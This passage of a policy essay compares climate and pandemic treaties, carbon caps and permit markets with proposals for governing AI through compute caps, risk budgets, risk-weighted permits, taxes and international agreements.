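Belfield accepts that compute is only a proxy for dangerous abilities. Regulating those abilities would be more direct, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, whereas regulators can estimate the compute in advance. The US executive order of 2023, since revoked, therefore required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act sets a similar threshold at 10^25. Neither threshold is a cap, because developers may exceed it if they meet extra requirements. A threshold that catches some harmless models therefore does limited damage, whereas a cap set at the wrong level would stop useful work or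 fail to stop dangerous work.

The attempt closest in spirit to the carbon budget is "Silicon Boundaries", which Thomä and Caldecott launched at Oxford in March 2026. They took the idea from planetary boundaries, a set of nine limits on environmental change within which scientists think humanity can live safely. A silicon boundary would be the point at which the contribution of AI, social media and other digital technologies to social instability outweighs their benefits. The project so far has more than thirty possible boundaries in nine categories, from loneliness and the loss of shared facts to autonomous weapons.

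None of the boundaries has a number yet. Thomä and Caldecott compare carbon with silicon in a diagram that shows 1.5°C for carbon and question marks for silicon. They acknowledge that the link between compute and harm is much less linear than it is for carbon, and that nobody knows at what level of compute the harms exceed the benefits. They also suggest that society might want less compute for personal use and more for health care. Regulators would then have to know what people were using the chips for, which they cannot learn by counting operations.

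Thomä and Caldecott argue against waiting for settled science, because some of the damage might be irreversible. That is a reasonable argument for research and precaution, but it does not help anyone choose the size of a cap. Climate scientists had measured the relationship between emissions and warming before they calculated a carbon budget.

### The cap in Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a cap comes from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes how the United States and China could slow AI down together and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction.

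In the scenario, governments first place nearly all advanced chips in monitored data centres. By the early 2030s, AI is running factories that build more chips and robots, and the economy is growing extremely fast. Countries therefore agree to limit growth in their production of compute and robots to fourfold a year. Companies buy permits at auction and can trade them, and the government shares the revenue among its citizens. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes the American limits for 2032 as 80 million robots and chips equivalent to 5 billion Nvidia H100s. A permit for one robot costs around $200,000.

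This is a very generous cap. Belfield estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of H100s, so the American limit would be at least fifty times as high. Fourfold annual growth is also about today's pace, since the total compute devoted to the most advanced models doubles every six months, according to figures in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026). The cap would stop AI-run factories from speeding up growth further, but it would not slow growth to a level that anybody has shown to be safe.

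Part of its purpose is to preserve the balance of power. Scott Alexander, who helped write some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase ninefold in a decade. In their summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox describe a limit of one doubling a year, apparently for the whole economy.

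Robots would be harder to cap than chips. The LessWrong reviewer largely supports the plan but expects long arguments over what counts as a robot, and suggests leaving robots out of the main agreement for a year or two. Consumer chips also pose difficulties. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A would leave them alone at first, but if their production roughly doubled, someone might be able to gather enough to train a dangerous model. Governments might then have to require permits for the chips or have manufacturers redesign them.

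### Why a fixed cap loosens every year

A tonne of carbon dioxide will do about as much harm in 2030 as it does now, but an operation on a chip will probably do more, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analyzed more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed that the gain had reached about four times a year. It may well be higher now that AI does some of the research.

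The table shows how much present-day compute a fixed cap would be equivalent to, if it starts at 1.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| 2.8 times (the 2024 estimate) | 2.8 | 23 | 181 |
| 3 times | 3 | 27 | 243 |
| 4 times (Amodei's guess) | 4 | 64 | 1,024 |

With efficiency tripling every year, a government that wanted to hold capabilities steady would have to cut its cap by two-thirds annually. A limit of 10^26 operations would fall to 3.7 × 10^24 after three years and would then affect many more companies. Belfield, by contrast, expects regulatory thresholds to rise so that they continue to cover only a few of the largest systems. A rising threshold keeps the burden on industry small, but it lets models with today's most worrying abilities escape scrutiny once they can be trained with less computing power.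 Belfield concedes that significant algorithmic improvements would weaken the case for regulating through compute.

Plan A would let the effective limit grow even faster. If chip production quadruples and efficiency triples each year, the effective compute from each year's new chips grows twelvefold a year and more than 1,700-fold in three years. Besides the chip cap, governments in this scenario set a ceiling on what models can do and require companies to publish their research, so that no company gains much by racing to find better algorithms.

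Gains in algorithmic efficiency may help small developers less than the averages suggest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models and could account for less than a hundredfold gain between 2012 and 2023, compared with the usual estimate of 22,000-fold. Most of the gain appeared only at large scale, particularly from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A small group with few chips would therefore benefit less than a company with a huge data centre, and is less likely to build a frontier system soon. But a cap on computing power could still weaken for the companies that matter most.

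A compute cap may also speed up the efficiency gains that weaken it. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American restrictions on chip exports pushed Chinese developers to become more efficient, and cite DeepSeek, which came close to the performance of leading models at a fraction of the cost. Governments want climate policy to encourage efficiency, because a steelmaker that makes twice as much steel per tonne of carbon dioxide does no extra damage to the climate. But if a developer gets twice as much ability from each chip, a compute cap becomes half as strict.

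Unlike a carbon budget, a cap on computing power can work only for a limited time. Alexander expects chips and algorithms to improve until a dangerous model needs only the kind of hardware a university might own, at which point no agreement based on counting chips could work. Kokotajlo's team plans for this, so Plan A treats the cap as a way to gain perhaps a decade or two for safety research.

### A budget for the risk itself

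If compute is a poor proxy for danger, governments might try to limit the danger directly. Suppose they agreed to accept no more than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. If the yearly risk is a constant *p*, the risk over a century is 1 − (1 − *p*)^100.

| Yearly risk | Sum of 100 yearly risks | Actual risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 9.5% |
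| 1% | 100% | 63% |

Small risks can be added together almost exactly, as tonnes of carbon dioxide can, so a budget of 1% a century allows about 0.01% a year. The sum substantially overstates the total only when the risks are large, because humanity can be destroyed only once. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century corresponds to about 0.18% a year if spread evenly. At that rate, the world would use up a 1% budget in five and a half years.

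A budget like this would let people compare the risks of a bioweapons programme with those of an AI training run, and it would show how quickly apparently small risks add up. A company that took a 0.1% risk with one new model would use up ten years of the world's allowance.

However, nobody can tell how much of a risk budget has been used. The world is likely to get through a century without an existential catastrophe whether the yearly risk is 0.01% or 0.1% (the chances are about 99% and 90%), so a safe century is only weak evidence that the risk is the lower of the two. Being 95% confident, from the record alone, that the yearly risk was below 0.01% would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, and if one did happen, no one would be left to correct the estimate.

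Engineers use limits on risk for some machines. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guideline is that the chance of damage to a reactor's core should be below 1 in 10,000 a year. Engineers estimate this chance from decades of records of how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail, and they can compare the results with thousands of reactor-years of experience. There are no similar records for an AI model that might pursue its own goals.

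For AI, a regulator would have to rely on people's judgement. If Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for unaligned AI is right, that risk alone would be ten times a budget of 1% a century. Fodor thinks the estimate is far too high, and if the true figure were a hundred times lower, AI would use only a tenth of the budget. A developer could hire whichever expert gave the lower number, and the regulator would have no measurement to prove that expert wrong.

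Ord's proposals to the British government did not include a numerical ceiling on risk, and nobody seems to have worked out a global risk budget in detail. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung came fairly close in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which recommended that developers decide what level of risk is acceptable. But they advised using these levels mainly to help decide which dangerous abilities should trigger extra precautions, because risk estimates are so unreliable, while evaluators can at least test whether a model has an ability.

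### How the EU's carbon market recovered from a bad start

If a government has something it can count, it still has to decide who may use how much. Cap-and-trade leaves much of that decision to a market. The government fixes a total, issues permits for it and penalises any firm that emits more than its permits cover. Suppose one factory can cut a tonne of emissions for €20 and another for €80. If permits cost €50, the first factory will make the cut and sell its spare permits to the second. The total stays under the cap, and the cuts happen where they are cheapest.

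The EU opened its emissions trading scheme in 2005 with little reliable information about how much each factory emitted. Governments relied heavily on estimates and gave out too many permits, mostly for free. The surplus became clear when companies published their first verified emissions in spring 2006. The permit price fell from about €30 to almost nothing by the end of 2007, partly because firms could not save these early permits for later years.

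The market collapsed a second time after the financial crisis. Factories produced less and needed fewer permits, but the cap did not adjust, and in 2013 the price dropped below €5. By then firms had about 2 billion spare permits, enough to cover more than a year's emissions.

The EU responded by postponing the sale of 900 million permits. In 2019 it introduced a reserve that automatically withdraws permits from the market when the surplus is large. Rules agreed in 2023 also made the cap fall faster, by 4.3% of a fixed baseline each year and by 4.4% from 2028. The price of a permit briefly passed €100 in February 2023.

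Emissions covered by the scheme have fallen by roughly 47%, as Christoph notes, but subsidies for wind and solar power, changes in gas prices and recessions also contributed. Bayer and Aklin (2020) estimated that the scheme reduced the EU's emissions by about 3.8% between 2008 and 2016, even though permits were cheap for most of that time. Colmer and colleagues (2025) compared French manufacturers inside the scheme with similar ones outside it and found that it had cut the participating firms' emissions by 14–16%, with no sign that the firms had shrunk. These results show that the scheme reduced emissions, but that it caused only part of the 47% fall.

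A compute market would probably go wrong in a different way. European emissions were flat or falling, so a surplus of permits could last for years. Demand for compute is quadrupling annually, so developers would absorb a 20% surplus in about seven weeks. The cap would soon become very tight, permits would be expensive, and developers would put great pressure on the government to issue more. The EU's experience suggests that an automatic rule for changing the number of permits should be in place before that pressure begins.

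The method of sharing out permits would matter too. Bornstein and Bedi describe two ways to give them away. Under grandfathering, each company receives a fraction of what it used in the past, so with a fraction of 0.9, a company that used 1,000 units gets 900. Under benchmarking, a company's allowance depends on its output and on how much an efficient producer would emit per unit of output. Grandfathering would reward the developers that had already built the largest data centres and leave newcomers to buy from their rivals. Benchmarking needs an agreed unit of output, which is easy to define for steel but not for AI. An auction avoids both problems but favours whoever has the most money.

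### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph's article for the World Economic Forum combines a cap on compute with an assessment of each developer's safety. A regulator would decide which training runs were high-stakes, cap the total compute for them and sell tradable permits. Independent evaluators would give each developer a multiplier based on its safeguards, so that a careless developer would need more permits than a careful one for the same amount of compute. Inspectors would make random checks, and penalties would increase for repeated violations. Some of the money raised could pay for testing and auditing in countries that cannot afford them.

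Suppose the regulator issues 100 permits, each covering one unit of compute at a multiplier of 1, and two developers start with 50 each.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 0.5 | 2 |
| Compute it wants | 60 units | 80 units |
| Permits it would need | 30 | 160 |
| Permits after A sells its spare 20 to B | 30 | 70 |
| Compute it can use | 60 units | 35 units |

The scheme works as intended here. Developer A trains the model it wanted and earns money from its safeguards, while B gets less than half of what it wanted. If permits cost $10 million each, B could save $350 million on its 35 units by lowering its multiplier from 2 to 1, so it has a good reason to invest in safety.

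It has just as good a reason to influence the evaluators. If they mistakenly lowered B's multiplier from 2 to 1, its 70 permits would cover 70 units of compute instead of 35. The two developers together would use 130 units instead of 95, even though the regulator had issued no extra permits. The same 100 permits would allow 200 units if every multiplier were 0.5, but only 50 if every multiplier were 2.

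In practice, the evaluators' opinion therefore sets the limit. A regulator can count chips precisely and still have little idea how much danger it has permitted, because somebody has to judge how much risk a given amount of compute creates. This gives up the main advantage of limiting compute, that outsiders could verify it.

The judgement is harder because developers need permits before training, when evaluators cannot yet test the model. Evaluators would have to rely on the company's plans, security and previous models, but new abilities can appear during training. If the multiplier went up after training, the developer would already have used the compute.

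Christoph compares the scheme to banking, where regulators require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. These risk weights failed before the 2008 crisis, when banks could hold very little capital against mortgage securities that credit-rating agencies had graded as extremely safe. The issuers of those securities paid the agencies, and many of the grades turned out to be badly wrong. AI evaluators would need an income that did not depend on the developers they assessed.

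Christoph also acknowledges that developers might split a large training run into pieces to stay below the threshold, and that governments might misuse the monitoring. He wants to solve these problems through better design, since "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all". That is often true for pollution, where even a low price leads to some cuts. It is less certain for catastrophic risk, because a permit could give a dangerous project official approval.

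Setting the lowest possible multiplier at 1 would remove some of the danger. Good safeguards could then spare a developer from a penalty but could never create room for extra compute. In the example, the two developers could use no more than 100 units between them, however generous the evaluators were. Safer companies would get a smaller reward, but the physical cap would still hold.

Bornstein and Bedi's similarly named proposal aims instead to reduce the electricity AI uses and help universities and small companies compete. Their market would reward developers for running models with fewer computations, which could work well for those aims. They also argue that it would make AI safer by reducing the power of a few large companies. But rewarding efficiency could also make models with dangerous abilities cheaper to run, which is the opposite of what a cap on catastrophic risk should do.

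### When a cap is better than a tax

Governments could tax compute instead of capping it. Martin Weitzman set out the standard way to compare the two policies in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). Governments don't know exactly what cuts in compute would cost, so a tax, which sets the price, may produce the wrong total, while a cap on the total may cost far more than expected. If they did know, they could get the same result with either policy, because they could work out which tax would bring the total down to the level they wanted.

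Weitzman showed that, in a simple case, the advantage of a tax over a cap is:

σ² × (*c* − *b*) ÷ 2*c*²

Here *b* is how steeply the harm from one more unit rises as the total grows, *c* is how steeply the cost of giving up one more unit rises as the cuts get deeper, and the variance σ² measures the government's uncertainty about costs. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 0.1, the result is 0.45σ², so the tax is better. If *b* is 5 instead, the result is −2σ², so the cap is better. Greater uncertainty about costs makes the choice more important but does not change which policy is better.

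Under the formula, a tax tends to be better than a cap for carbon dioxide. One year's emissions are a small part of the total people have put into the air, so the damage from an extra tonne hardly depends on whether the world emits 42 or 43 billion tonnes that year. The EU chose a cap largely for political reasons. It had tried to agree a carbon tax in the 1990s, but a tax, unlike a trading scheme, needed the consent of every member state.

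The case for capping compute rather than taxing it is stronger if training becomes dangerous above some threshold. Suppose that training runs of up to 120 units are safe and anything larger could produce a model that nobody can control. A government sets a tax that it expects will hold developers to 100 units, but they value compute more than it thought and use 150. The tax raises plenty of money but fails to keep training runs below the threshold. A cap of 100 units would have done so, provided that the government could enforce it.

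Nobody knows where such a line is. If it could be anywhere in a wide range, each increase in compute adds a similar amount to the chance of crossing it, so the expected harm rises gradually instead of jumping at one point. That makes *b* smaller and weakens the argument for a cap. Better algorithms would also lower the line, so a cap that was safe one year might be too high the next.

A tax may not slow a race, because a company that expects enormous profits from being first might pay almost any tax on its chips, and a government that considers AI vital to its security might refund the money. In the economic model of Growiec and colleagues, Plan A's permits have the same effect as a tax on robots and compute whose revenue goes to citizens. That equivalence may be good enough for studying inequality, which was their purpose. They also point out that permits are harder to evade, since companies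 must buy them before building anything.

Governments can combine a cap with a tax, for example by selling extra permits if the permit price goes above a set level. This is sensible for carbon, because a few more tonnes in an expensive year do little harm. Selling extra permits would be a mistake under a cap meant to prevent catastrophe, because the price would be highest when developers most wanted to exceed the limit. A cap makes most sense if there is good evidence that training runs become dangerous at a size not far above today's largest, and if the government is willing to lower the cap as algorithms improve. Without that evidence, a tax on large training runs would at least pay for safety testing and show how much developers are prepared to spend on compute.

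## Climate treaties and framework agreements on pandemics and AI

A government can cap carbon emissions or computing power at home, but not at a factory or data centre abroad. Limits abroad require agreements between countries, and governments have mostly negotiated their climate agreements in stages. They began with a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and creates a permanent forum but leaves binding detail to later agreements.

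In the 1992 climate convention, countries promised to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate but did not say how much warming was dangerous. They agreed to report their emissions, pay for a secretariat and meet every year at Conferences of the Parties (COPs). After 2015, COPs became a primary tool for working out how to carry out the Paris Agreement (ABC News, *What to know about COP31*, 2026).

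A framework convention lets a country join before anyone knows what the later rules will require. The US Senate unanimously approved the UN climate convention in 1992. Five years later it voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would bind the United States to cuts without also binding developing countries. But a convention can go a long time with few substantive obligations. Members of the climate convention have never agreed on voting rules, so they decide by consensus or something close to it, and a few determined governments can block a decision.

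### Kyoto, Paris and Montreal

Governments first tried to fill in the detail by negotiating targets. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the EU accepted a cut of 8%, the United States 7% and Japan 6%, while Australia won the right to an 8% increase. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), the bargaining took three years and the protocol took another eight to enter into force. President Clinton signed it, but President Bush rejected it in 2001, partly because China and India had no targets.

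Kyoto's targets were legally binding, but the penalty for missing one was weak. A country that exceeded its target had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%. It could avoid this by refusing a new target or by leaving. Canada had promised a 6% cut but was heading for a large overshoot when it announced in 2011 that it would withdraw.

In the Paris Agreement, governments stopped negotiating one another's emissions targets and adopted a system called pledge and review. Each country sets its own target, reports on its progress and submits a new target every five years. Cihon and colleagues argue that negotiators weakened the agreement so that the American president could join without a Senate vote. In the last hours of the talks, the US delegation insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in a line about rich countries cutting emissions. Nearly every country joined, but none is legally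 required to meet its target.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful environmental treaty, and it also grew out of a framework convention, signed in Vienna two years earlier. The protocol phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in fridges and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the protocol, so staying out meant losing customers. Poorer members had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 richer members paid the poorer ones' additional costs. Members can also vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, and the new limits bind the countries that voted against them. Every country in the UN has joined, and production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals has fallen by about 99%.

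The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because of its design, but also because the problem was much easier than climate change. A few companies made CFCs, with DuPont alone producing about a quarter, and substitutes were close to ready. The United States also had a stronger selfish reason to cut CFCs than any government has ever had to cut carbon dioxide. Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) cites an American government estimate that the protocol would bring the country about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. The estimated benefits were about $1.4 trillion even if the United States acted alone.

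Hydrofluorocarbons, some of the substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. The Montreal Protocol encouraged their use for decades while the climate treaties tried to cut emissions. Governments did not amend the protocol to phase them down until 2016.

### Total effort, the weakest participant and the best effort

Barrett's later book, *Why Cooperate?* (2007), helps explain why some problems suit a treaty better than others. It groups global public goods, which benefit every country, according to which countries' efforts determine how much everyone gets.

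| What the result depends on | Example | Result | If the country giving 2 stops | If the country giving 8 stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Cutting emissions | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| The weakest participant | Containing a pathogen | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The single best effort | Inventing a vaccine | 8 | 8 | 5 |

When the result depends on countries' total effort, a treaty can work without a few of them, because every pledge helps and a missing country only reduces the total. A climate-style treaty should work best on such problems, but countries are also most tempted there to let others do the work, so the treaty is likely to attract many members and too little effort. The Montreal Protocol countered that temptation with trade restrictions, but the Paris Agreement has nothing similar.

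Letting each country choose its own target is a bad idea when the result depends on the country that does the least. But the incentives are better, because a country gains from doing its part as long as the others do theirs, and rich countries gain from paying for those that cannot afford it. Smallpox survived in Somalia until 1977, and no country could safely stop vaccinating until health workers had eradicated it there. A treaty for this kind of problem needs minimum standards, inspections and money for the poorest members.

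A problem that one actor's best effort can solve hardly needs a treaty. For example, one rich country or company can invent a vaccine that works for everybody, although paying for it and sharing it are harder.

### Which kind of problem is dangerous AI?

There is a good case that the weakest participant matters most. If one developer loses control of a very capable system, its rivals' precautions will not protect anyone. Ho and colleagues add that people can use AI products across borders, so a country that regulates alone may be unable to manage the risks even within its own territory.

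But developers' risks also add up, somewhat as emissions do, so a treaty can be well worth having even if one developer doesn't sign. If ten developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. If nine sign a treaty and reduce their risk to 0.1% each while the tenth changes nothing, the total falls to 1.9%.

The result depends on how the tenth developer reacts. If it rushes to overtake its rivals when they slow down, the risk it creates might rise to 10%. The total risk would then be 10.8%, which is higher than with no treaty. Similarly, a factory may move abroad to escape a carbon cap, but its emissions there rarely exceed all the cuts made at home.

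Discovering a reliable way to control advanced AI systems depends on the best effort, since a single laboratory could find the method and publish it for everyone to use. Safety would still depend on the weakest participant, because other developers would have to adopt the method, and some might refuse if it made their models slower or more expensive.

Barrett has another category, mutual restraint, for things that countries must agree not to do, such as testing nuclear weapons. This may describe the most dangerous AI projects better than any category in the table. Restraint usually depends on countries being able to check that others are holding back, but under pledge and review, countries largely report on themselves.

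For now, few companies can afford to train the largest models, so the weakest participant comes from a small group. An agreement between the countries that host these companies could cover most of the danger. That will become harder as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train dangerous models. A treaty on loss of control over AI should therefore start with strict rules for a few countries, which makes the Paris Agreement a poor model. A looser, universal forum suits the less dramatic harms that build up across many users and countries.

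### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

Members of the World Health Organization adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after three years of negotiation. They agreed in general terms to improve disease surveillance and to spread production of vaccines and medicines more widely. The proposed text from that April (WHO 2025) provides for a conference of the parties, regular reports from members, and annexes and protocols that governments can add later. Every five years, the conference will review how the agreement is working.

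Negotiators of the pandemic agreement could not settle how countries should share dangerous pathogens and what they should get in return. They put the principles in the agreement and left the details to an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing. The deferral was deliberate, according to Health Policy Watch's *The pandemic agreement is adopted*, and without it countries might not have adopted any agreement.

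Under the principles, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In an emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO, at least half of that share for free. Countries disagree about what researchers and companies must promise before they see the data. Many poorer countries want users to register and sign contracts first. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute said in NPR's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) that these countries had "very bitter memories" of Covid-19, when rich countries bought up the vaccines. Richer countries reply that contracts would slow research when speed mattered most. Chinese scientists put the coronavirus genome in a public database in January 2020, which helped companies develop vaccines quickly.

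James Love, who runs the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, has suggested leaving the data open and attaching the conditions to products. A company would have to sign a contract before it could sell its vaccine in a participating country. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network objects that by then poorer countries would have lost their bargaining power, and that a company could refuse.

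Barrett's categories clarify the dispute. Containing an outbreak depends on the countries with the weakest health systems, while inventing a vaccine depends on the countries with the strongest drug companies. Each side controls something the other needs, so a deal could benefit both, but either can withhold its part. Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO in 2007 because it expected foreign companies to turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011, WHO's members agreed to exchange samples for vaccines, but only for pandemic influenza.

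The annex was originally due in May 2026. That September, negotiators were still discussing the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential", the role of laboratories and databases, and who should sit on the advisory group (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, described considerable progress on both access and benefits (APA, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Governments now hope to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

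No country can sign or ratify the pandemic agreement until WHO's members finish its annex. Greenup, Morich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* that the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force, which could take years. The climate convention, by contrast, entered into force in 1994, three years before governments agreed any binding targets, so its members could start meeting and reporting while they argued about the rest. WHO's members have also left some terms to a separate document, but they gave up most of this head start because rich countries would have less incentive to finish the annex if the agreement could take effect first.

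The Pandemic Agreement's conference, reports and power to add protocols resemble climate law, but the drafters had a closer model in WHO's 2003 tobacco convention. Public health lawyers had based that convention's design on environmental treaties in the 1990s. The clearest element the drafters took from climate law was the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which rich countries should do more. It appeared in the first full draft in 2023, but negotiators later dropped it. The exchange of samples for benefits comes from agreements on biodiversity and influenza, so the climate convention influenced the Pandemic Agreement less than their similar structures suggest.

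### Proposals for an AI treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls it the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It has a conference of the parties, but its subject is human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and they have some freedom in how they apply it to private companies. It would therefore do little to stop a company or an army from building an AI system that nobody could control.

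In 2024, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a broader version in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*. Their proposal follows the climate convention more closely. Governments would first agree on general aims, then add protocols on particular subjects. The aims would cover the benefits of AI as well as its dangers, which would give countries with little interest in catastrophic risk a reason to join. But Kyoto took eleven years from the first talks to entry into force. If the protocol on dangerous systems took as long, the systems it was meant to prevent might already exist.

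Ho and colleagues suggested an organisation that would set safety standards for advanced AI, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. The main difficulties they saw were persuading countries to join and keeping the standards up to date. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack and colleagues, proposed using trade restrictions to persuade countries to take part. An international body would certify countries whose AI regulation met its standards. Members would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them AI chips.

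This is much closer to Montreal than to Paris, and it is probably the most useful idea that an AI treaty could take from environmental law. The supply chain for advanced chips runs through a handful of companies, so the export ban could hurt. The import ban would be harder to apply, because a customs officer can test a fridge for CFCs but can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design it. Montreal was also easy because DuPont could sell a substitute for CFCs, whereas nobody has a safe replacement for the most capable AI that offers the same profits or military advantages.

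Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, instead starts with a deal between the United States and China. This suits the current concentration of AI companies in those two countries better than a conference of nearly 200 countries would, but it leaves all other countries subject to rules that two governments wrote.

### AI summits and the UN's Global Dialogue

Governments have not put these ideas into practice, but they have held summits on AI. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that recognised AI's potential for catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026.

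These summits are not held under a treaty, unlike the climate COPs to which people sometimes compare them. The nearest thing to a COP for AI is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026.

| | Climate COPs | AI summits | UN Global Dialogue on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | A 1992 treaty | An invitation from the host | A 2025 General Assembly resolution |
| Who can take part | Nearly 200 member countries | Whoever the host invites | All UN members, with companies and civil society |
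| Frequency | Yearly | Four between November 2023 and February 2026 | Yearly, at least in 2026 and 2027 |
| What countries must report | Emissions and progress on targets | Nothing | Nothing |
| Result | Decisions by consensus | Voluntary declarations and company promises | A summary by the co-chairs |

The summits' great advantage is speed, since a host can invite companies, change the agenda and get a statement within months. But the agenda can drift. The first was called the AI Safety Summit, the third the AI Action Summit and the fourth the AI Impact Summit, and catastrophic risk became less prominent over the series. A climate conference can't so easily drop emissions from its agenda, because a treaty obliges its members to report them.

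The Seoul commitments are the closest thing AI governance has to pledge and review. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have published frameworks in which they set their own limits, much as countries do under the Paris Agreement. But AI governance has nothing like the global stocktake, since no government or international body has the job of judging whether the companies' promises, taken together, would prevent a catastrophe.

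The Global Dialogue could take on some of this work, since it meets yearly and receives the UN scientific panel's reports. But it deals only with non-military AI, and the General Assembly gave it no power to make rules. Its members could discuss a framework convention there, but they would have to decide that they wanted a treaty before the Dialogue could become the start of one.

### One central body or many?

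Cihon and colleagues asked in 2020 whether AI governance needed a single international body or could work through many separate ones. They found arguments for both in the history of trade, environmental and other agreements.

A central body has more authority than several separate ones. The World Trade Organization's rules have become so powerful that negotiators in other fields adjust to them, and environmental treaties have avoided trade restrictions for fear of clashing with them. Taking part in one body also costs less than taking part in many, which matters to small countries and charities that cannot send an expert to every meeting. A central body can also prevent contradictions like the one over hydrofluorocarbons.

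However, central bodies are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 participants took 91 months to agree to cut them by 38%. Talks of that length that began when OpenAI released ChatGPT would end in the middle of 2030. A central body can also be hard to reform, and companies that want to influence it have only one place to lobby. If it fails publicly, governments may be reluctant to try anything else.

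Cihon and colleagues also note that a treaty can have many members or strict rules, but rarely both. Negotiators of the Paris Agreement gave up strict rules to get the United States to join. Cihon and colleagues thought powerful countries might join at least some agreements if each covered a narrower subject. They concluded that a central body would be valuable if it were well designed, but could be worse than none if it were not. In the meantime, they recommended monitoring whether the scattered efforts were starting to fit together.

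AI governance has remained fragmented, as expected. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference lists initiatives by the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the BRICS countries and several regional groups, most of them statements of principle. China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. There is little sign that these efforts are forming a system that could restrain a dangerous project. A single body for every use of AI would probably also be too slow and too weak to restrain one. Given this history, a narrow treaty on the most capable systems, with the wider forums left as they are, looks like the better option.

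### When the largest participant leaves

On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations. The memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists the IPCC and the UN climate convention. The country's second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect twenty days later.

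Leaving the convention takes a year. The UN received the American notice on 27 February 2026, so the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026). No other country has announced that it would leave. The IPCC has no formal exit procedure, so a government leaves by no longer attending, nominating authors or paying. The United States stopped doing all three in 2025.

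The loss of US funding matters most in the short term. US contributions usually made up about 22% of the core budget of the convention's secretariat, and the country has provided around 30% of all voluntary contributions to the IPCC, about $67 million, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026). Michael Bloomberg and other philanthropists have promised to cover the secretariat's shortfall. American universities are raising money to send scientists to IPCC meetings, and 55 of the next assessment's authors work at US institutions. Private donors can pay for staff and flights, but they can't replace the official emissions data that the US government has stopped reporting or make commitments on its behalf.

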